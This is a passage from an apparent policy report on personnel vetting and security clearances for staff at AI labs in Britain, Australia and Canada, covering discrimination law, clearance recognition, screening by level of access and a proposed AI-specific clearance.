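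The rule could still be worthwhile, because one theft could be extremely expensive. If each exclusion costs a lab £200,000 in recruitment and lost work, then at 530 exclusions per theft, the rule costs about £106 million for each theft it prevents. That would be poor value for protecting an ordinary product plan, but it might be worth paying to protect the weights of a leading model if no cheaper control, such as requiring two people to approve any copy, would work as well. The £106 million doesn't include the harm to the people excluded, nearly all of whom would have done nothing wrong.

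A similar calculation for residence tests would need espionage rates by length of residence, which are hard to find. Choosing a five-year threshold over a three-year one is a judgement about which records vetters need, because there is no good evidence that people become less likely to spy in their fourth or fifth year.

### What discrimination law allows

A lab that applies a government's clearance rule is usually much safer legally than one that writes its own. The law in all three countries allows some nationality requirements, but the exceptions differ.

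In Britain, an employer cannot normally justify treating someone worse because of nationality. The Equality Act 2010 makes an exception for proportionate national security measures, which private employers can rely on as well as the government. Another exception covers nationality and residence conditions that employers impose to comply with legislation or with arrangements a minister has approved. If a government department requires British citizens for a contract, the lab should ask what authority it has for the requirement and keep a record of the answer.

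If a British lab decided on its own initiative to bar foreign nationals from its model weights, it would have to show that it did so to protect national security and that a less drastic measure would not have been enough. Protecting commercial secrets would not be a valid justification. A residence requirement is easier to defend because it generally counts as indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify if the requirement is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

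Australia's federal Racial Discrimination Act 1975 covers national origin, which courts have distinguished from citizenship, so a citizens-only rule for clearances does not automatically breach it. But state laws also apply to a private lab, and those of New South Wales and Victoria expressly cover nationality. Defence contractors, including Boeing and BAE Systems, have asked state authorities for exemptions to follow American arms-export rules that restrict access by nationality. A Sydney lab that followed American instructions to adopt similar restrictions might also need an exemption.

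Most private employers in Canada come under provincial law, so whether they can restrict jobs by citizenship or residence status depends on the province. Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits discrimination because of citizenship but allows a citizenship requirement that the law imposes or authorises. In *Imperial Oil v Haseeb* (2023), Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a finding that Imperial Oil had discriminated against an engineering graduate by requiring permanent eligibility to work in Canada, which it tested by asking for proof of citizenship or permanent residence. A Toronto lab that limited a team to citizens and permanent residents for its own convenience could face a similar claim. It would have a stronger defence if a federal contract required Top Secret clearance, though it might still have to show that the job needed that level of clearance.

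Federal departments are bound by the Canadian Human Rights Act, whose prohibited grounds of discrimination include national or ethnic origin but not citizenship. If someone complains about a department's decision and a minister certifies that the decision was based on Canadian security considerations, the Canadian Human Rights Commission can dismiss the complaint or refer it to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency.

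Informal screening by managers is probably the greater legal risk. A manager who has read about the Ding case might quietly keep a Chinese-born British citizen off a sensitive project, even though the employee meets every nationality rule and no vetting officer has raised a concern. That would be national-origin discrimination, which the lab would struggle to defend in any of the three countries.

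## Choosing what to do about staff who cannot be cleared

A lab that takes on classified work will often want someone on the project who cannot get a clearance, or cannot get one in time. The lab can arrange the work around that person, check whether they already hold a clearance in another country, do its own screening for work that is sensitive but not classified, or ask the government to change the rules. Reorganising the team is a sensible first step because a lab can do it in a week, while a change in the law may take years.

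### Limiting clearance to the posts that need it

The easiest step is to mark which of the project's tasks involve classified information, systems or sites. People can usually design, train and test a model on ordinary data without a clearance, but they need one to install or maintain it on a classified network.

OpenAI has a separate Industrial Security team in the United States that obtains clearances and briefings for employees on classified programmes, according to its job advert *Personnel Security Specialist*. For this role, OpenAI prefers candidates who already have Top Secret eligibility and offers $126,000 to $175,000 plus equity. A separate team would be a heavy overhead for a lab with one small contract, but the lab could probably share the work among its existing security staff.

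More seriously, the cleared group may leave out the people who know the model best. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said that roughly half of the company's research team were not US persons, according to ClearanceJobs. American law counts permanent residents as US persons, so if Mulligan meant the term in that sense, citizens probably make up less than half of the team.

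Suppose a model fails on a Secret network, and the only engineer who understands the fault has no clearance. Her cleared colleague cannot show her the logs. He can try to reproduce the fault on an unclassified copy with made-up data, which should work if the problem is in the software but not if it depends on the secret documents. If he can't reproduce it, he has to describe the fault without revealing anything classified and try her suggestions one at a time. A repair that would take her an afternoon might take a week. Interim access may help in an emergency, but it is unsuitable for routine maintenance.

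A lab can also have enough cleared people in total but too few in one specialism. Suppose a project needs two cleared people in each of four specialisms, so that one can cover when the other is on holiday, and the lab has five people in each specialism. The table shows the chance that the lab can fill every post, assuming that each person's eligibility is independent of their colleagues'.

| Share of staff who can be cleared | Chance of at least two in a given specialism | Chance of at least two in all four |
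|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | 19% |
| 50% | 81% | 44% |
| 85% | 99.8% | 99% |

These shares match the invented team of 100, half of whom were eligible for NV1. A lab with the same mix would still, more likely than not, be short of eligible people in at least one specialism. It could train a cleared engineer in a second specialism or recruit one more citizen, but it needs to find the gap before it signs the contract.

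If a lab divides work by clearance, uncleared researchers may never learn how their model performed in government use, and may repeat its weaknesses in the next one. Some will also resent being kept off the most interesting project for reasons they cannot change.

### The UK AI Security Institute's hiring terms

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, recruits from much the same pool as the labs and sets vetting requirements post by post. According to AISI's *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas. Some roles need no vetting. Candidates for non-technical roles must meet the stricter civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

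Two AI Security Institute (AISI) job adverts that closed in September 2026 show how far vetting requirements can differ within one organisation. The *Misuse Red Team* advert was for people to attack the safeguards of frontier models and share their findings with the companies and with governments. Recruits needed only the BPSS, although AISI strongly preferred candidates eligible for CTC. The *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert was for someone to study whether specialised biological models have dangerous capabilities, and the person hired had to obtain both SC and DV.

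The table also includes two other AISI adverts. AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* is for an earlier post in the chemical and biological team. The other advert is for a research post, and a jobs site reposted it without a clear date.

| AISI page | Vetting | Usual UK residence | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers page | Depends on the role | 2 years or more for CTC and SC, 10 or more for DV | Almost any for technical roles |
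| Misuse Red Team | BPSS, with CTC eligibility preferred | Not given | Any may be possible |
| Biological models | SC and DV | 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV | Any may be possible |
| Earlier chem-bio post | DV | Not given | DV "largely restricted to UK nationals" |
| Reposted research post | SC preferred, DV possible | 2 years for SC, around 5 for DV | Not given |

AISI published all of these residence figures, but they are inconsistent. Its two-year figure for SC is below the three-to-ten-year range in the Cabinet Office's 2018 policy, so either the policy has since changed or AISI is willing to put forward people whom other sponsors would turn away. For the invented team, requiring two years of unbroken residence instead of five would raise the number eligible for SC from 50 to 75. A lab whose sponsor insists on five years could reasonably ask why AISI sometimes accepts less.

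AISI has also been inconsistent about nationality. The general guidance on DV has no citizenship condition, but the earlier chem-bio advert warned of a nationality restriction that overrode AISI's usual openness to all nationalities. The 2026 advert dropped the warning, but its application form asks whether candidates are citizens of any Five Eyes country, without explaining why. AISI may want to know who could read material that carries a nationality caveat.

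The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asks for five to ten years of continuous residence in the UK or another NATO country for many of its defence and security posts. The engineer back from six years in California could therefore meet this residence test, even if she would fail one that counted only UK residence. But her birthplace, foreign connections and any nationality she once held can also restrict her eligibility, because the institute's partners impose their own conditions. In June 2026 the institute advertised a two-year post that required eligibility for DV. A six-month wait for clearance would use up a quarter of that contract before the cleared work began.

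Australia's and Canada's AI safety institutes sit within government, so public service rules give a first idea of whom they can employ. Under Australia's Public Service Act 1999, an agency can hire a non-citizen only if its head considers it appropriate. A non-citizen would also need an eligibility waiver for any post that requires a clearance. Canada gives citizens and permanent residents equal preference in openly advertised federal jobs. The Canadian institute also supports research through CIFAR, a research organisation outside the public service, so some of its researchers need not be federal employees. The individual advert is a better guide for candidates, since AISI's adverts show that requirements can differ greatly between posts.

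A lab can copy AISI's practice of setting vetting requirements for each post, but it would have less control over the result. AISI is part of a department that can request vetting for its own staff, whereas a lab depends on its customer to request it. However, a lab can usually find other work for someone who fails DV, while a chem-bio researcher at AISI who fails it cannot keep the job.

### Using a clearance from another Five Eyes country

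Some staff who seem impossible to clear already hold a clearance from another country, such as a British engineer with SC clearance who moves from London to Sydney. Australia has the clearest published process for recognising foreign clearances.

The Australian sponsor needs a citizenship waiver for the engineer, as it would for any other foreign national. It creates a profile for the engineer in AGSVA's online system and names the country and agency that issued the clearance. Once AGSVA has accepted the waiver, it contacts that agency to confirm the clearance is current and updates the profile. Recognition replaces most of the vetting, but the sponsor still has to make the business case, which is the harder part. An Australian citizen who obtained a clearance while working in London should be better off, since she presumably needs no waiver.

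Defence work has a more convenient route. Australia can recognise a foreign national's clearance for up to 12 months if they are travelling there on Defence business and their country has a Security of Information Agreement with Australia. Their home authorities confirm the clearance level before the request goes to AGSVA. AGSVA describes this route separately from the waiver process. A lab could use it to bring a cleared engineer from London for a three-month installation, but it would not suit someone moving to Sydney permanently.

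UKSV transfers clearances between British sponsors, at the same level or a lower one. It can also extract the SC element from a DV that has expired or that the holder no longer needs. A London lab can therefore shorten its wait by recruiting people who already hold a British clearance. UKSV's guidance for clearance holders includes no similar transfer for Australian or Canadian clearances, and refers people who handle other governments' material to separate guidance. A lab should assume that holders of those clearances will need British vetting, and ask the sponsor whether the foreign clearance would shorten it.

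Canada gives a foreign clearance some weight as evidence. The holder must still go through Canadian vetting but usually doesn't have to provide foreign police certificates. The same engineer with British SC would need an exceptional business case in Sydney, but in Toronto would go through Canadian vetting, possibly with less paperwork.

All of this depends on the old clearance still being valid when the engineer arrives, so a lab should contact both sponsors before changing her contract.

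Recognition also carries some security risk, because the receiving country relies on checks that another government made, perhaps years ago. UKSV calls vetting a snapshot, and a foreign agency may never see changes that a holder has since reported at home. The main limitation for a lab is that few people will benefit. Of the 25 allied nationals in the invented team of 100, only those who had done classified work at home could use this route. If one in five had, it would help five people, and it would not help most staff from India, China or Brazil.

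### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal for screening by access

Much of a lab's most sensitive material is not classified, so the lab can decide who gets access to it. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue that labs should screen people according to the damage they could do with their access, rather than treat every foreigner as a threat.

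They were responding to a recent American order that restricted access to a lab's models by nationality. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut its own foreign employees out of the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. An order like this would also affect a British engineer in London, whatever British clearance he held, because the Commerce Department counts him as a foreign person.

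The proposal relies on the deemed export rule in American export law. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Defence, aerospace and chip companies have dealt with the rule for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

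Khawam and Schnabel would adapt these plans to AI. An aerospace firm can log who opens a drawing, but a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. They therefore want labs to log what staff type into internal models and what the models produce. They would also match personnel screening to three levels of access.

| Access | Screening |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and a search of official lists of restricted people |
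| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber dangers | A review of the person's substantive contacts with particular countries |
| Moving raw model weights or disabling a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, an assessment like the one for a government clearance, and continuous vetting |

The term "substantive contacts" comes from American arms-export rules. It covers regular travel to a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. At the top level, labs would borrow the government's clearance criteria, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

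Most of this looks affordable. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people has 200 at the middle level and 20 at the top, and a review takes three hours at the middle level and 40 hours at the top. The first round would take 1,400 hours, a little under one person's working year. These numbers are invented and leave out continuous vetting, but even several times as much work would cost less than replacing a few senior researchers.

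Under the proposal, nationality would still matter for roles that involve controlled technology, because the lab may need a licence for each foreign national. There are exceptions for nationals of some partner countries but not for Chinese nationals. The lab has to keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. For military technology, American policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel therefore accept that a lab would probably have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests, but would not exclude them from the models in general.

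A contacts review will also affect foreign-born staff most. An engineer who phones his mother in Shenzhen every Sunday, for example, has continuing contact with a Chinese national. Unlike a citizenship test, though, the review lets someone look at the facts and decide that the calls are harmless. It can also identify a British citizen with an undeclared stake in a company abroad, whom a citizenship test would miss.

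In January, eleven US senators urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They argued that vetting cannot protect against laws that force those citizens to help Chinese intelligence. They have a point, since a researcher who passes every check may be threatened later, but so may a naturalised citizen with parents in China. Logging and requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights would limit the damage in either case.

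Khawam and Schnabel rely on long experience in other industries rather than figures for thefts prevented. It is therefore uncertain how many insiders their middle level of screening would catch, especially if a dishonest employee leaves a contact off the form.

### What labs do already

The large American labs have adopted parts of this approach. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and says it vets personnel strictly and monitors insider risk. Meta keeps its superintelligence team in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

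According to Futurism, OpenAI has also limited how many employees can access sensitive information such as new algorithms, and blocks its computers from making outside connections without approval. These controls apply to American citizens and foreigners alike. The October arrest at OpenAI shows that they do not always keep an employee out of a room, though staff did find the recorder.

It is much less clear how deeply the companies vet individuals. "Strict personnel vetting" could mean a conversation about foreign contacts or only a criminal record check, and a customer that plans to rely on it should ask which.

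### What a company cannot check without the state

A company can call former employers, confirm degrees, read a candidate's publications and ask about money and family. It cannot search MI5's files or ask a foreign intelligence service about a candidate, though the National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, advises companies on personnel security. In Britain, a company also normally cannot see spent convictions unless the law makes an exception for the job.

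A lab's own checks may not catch a false identity. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in its securities filing, describes people seeking jobs under false identities and expects the attempts to continue. A lab can compare a passport with a face and insist on meeting the applicant, but if a foreign government has issued a genuine passport in an invented name, only another government is likely to know that the name is invented.

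Privacy law can widen the gap. California, where most frontier labs are based, requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate to disclose the report's scope, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. In Britain, too, employees can generally request the personal data that an employer holds about them. Candidates might reply that they cannot correct an assessment they cannot see, and anyone with a common name has reason to worry about being mistaken for someone else.

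Khawam and Schnabel want the government to hold the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum provides a basis for this by listing help with personnel vetting among the ways American agencies may assist AI companies. Khawam and Schnabel also suggest that Congress override the state rules for a narrow set of AI jobs. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further and argue that the federal government must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility, not a private business decision.

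If the state does the checking, however, the lab loses some control over its hiring. The government might recommend, without giving reasons, that the lab keep a researcher away from the weights. The researcher could then lose her role without the interview that Canada requires before a refusal, or the appeal panel that Britain offers to existing employees. Any government that offers these checks should also offer a review. A British or Australian office would also need the local government to take part, because American agencies know little about most people in London or Sydney.

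### Faster citizenship for key staff

In April 2026 Mulligan described foreign AI workers as a strategic asset and called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI would benefit commercially from such a policy. But Mulligan will have known the security objections, because she had spent nearly 20 years in government posts, including at the Department of Defense and the National Security Council (UCLA School of Law, *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security*, 2026).

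Gaining citizenship would help most in Australia, where a national of an allied country with a well-documented past could become eligible for NV1 clearance on the day of the citizenship ceremony. In Canada it would matter only at Top Secret and above, and in Britain it would matter very little.

Granting citizenship sooner would not supply missing records. If Australia let AI researchers become citizens after two years instead of four, AGSVA would have to verify about eight years of a new citizen's life abroad for NV1, instead of about six.

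Governments require citizenship partly because they take it as a sign of lasting commitment to the country. Granting it early so that people can meet the requirement makes it a weaker sign. Citizenship is also permanent, while a job at a lab may last 18 months. Nurses and engineers who have waited years in the ordinary queue may reasonably ask why AI researchers should go first.

A special route for lab employees also looks politically difficult. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in the winter of 2024–25 that nobody on the AI team would work on immigration policy. Lawfare argues that highly skilled immigration is popular with voters, but the OpenAI arrest has probably made such a route harder to win support for, particularly since the defendant was about to have a naturalisation interview.

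### A special clearance for AI work

A government could instead create a clearance for people with access to frontier models. It might be open to foreign nationals, focus on contacts and finances, and remain valid for as long as the holder works in the field, so an engineer could keep it when moving between labs. Britain's separate check for airport workers is a precedent for a clearance designed for one workforce.

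One argument for vetting lab staff in advance is speed in an emergency. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most AI experts work outside government, and that American hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring them in quickly enough for a national security crisis. A government that had already vetted a few dozen people at each lab could call on them the same day. Britain, Australia and Canada currently require a particular post and a sponsor before vetting someone, so they would have to change that rule to build such a reserve.

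The new clearance would be of limited use for existing classified work. An engineer who held it could be trusted with model weights but could not read a SECRET document unless the department that owned the document accepted the clearance. Nationality caveats would still apply, and other governments would have to agree before she could see their material. A lab might end up running two clearance systems, with some staff going through both.

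It would also extend the state's control over private research. Someone who loses a government clearance today can still do most jobs at a lab, but someone who lost an AI clearance might be unable to work in the field at all. The vetting agencies would need more staff, too. If the scheme covered 5,000 people and used checks as thorough as DV, it would create the same queue as the mandate described earlier. Britain abandoned its last attempt to introduce new clearance levels because departments could not afford it. A pilot for the few people at each lab who can copy the weights would be much cheaper, and would give the government some evidence before it decided whether anyone else needed the clearance.
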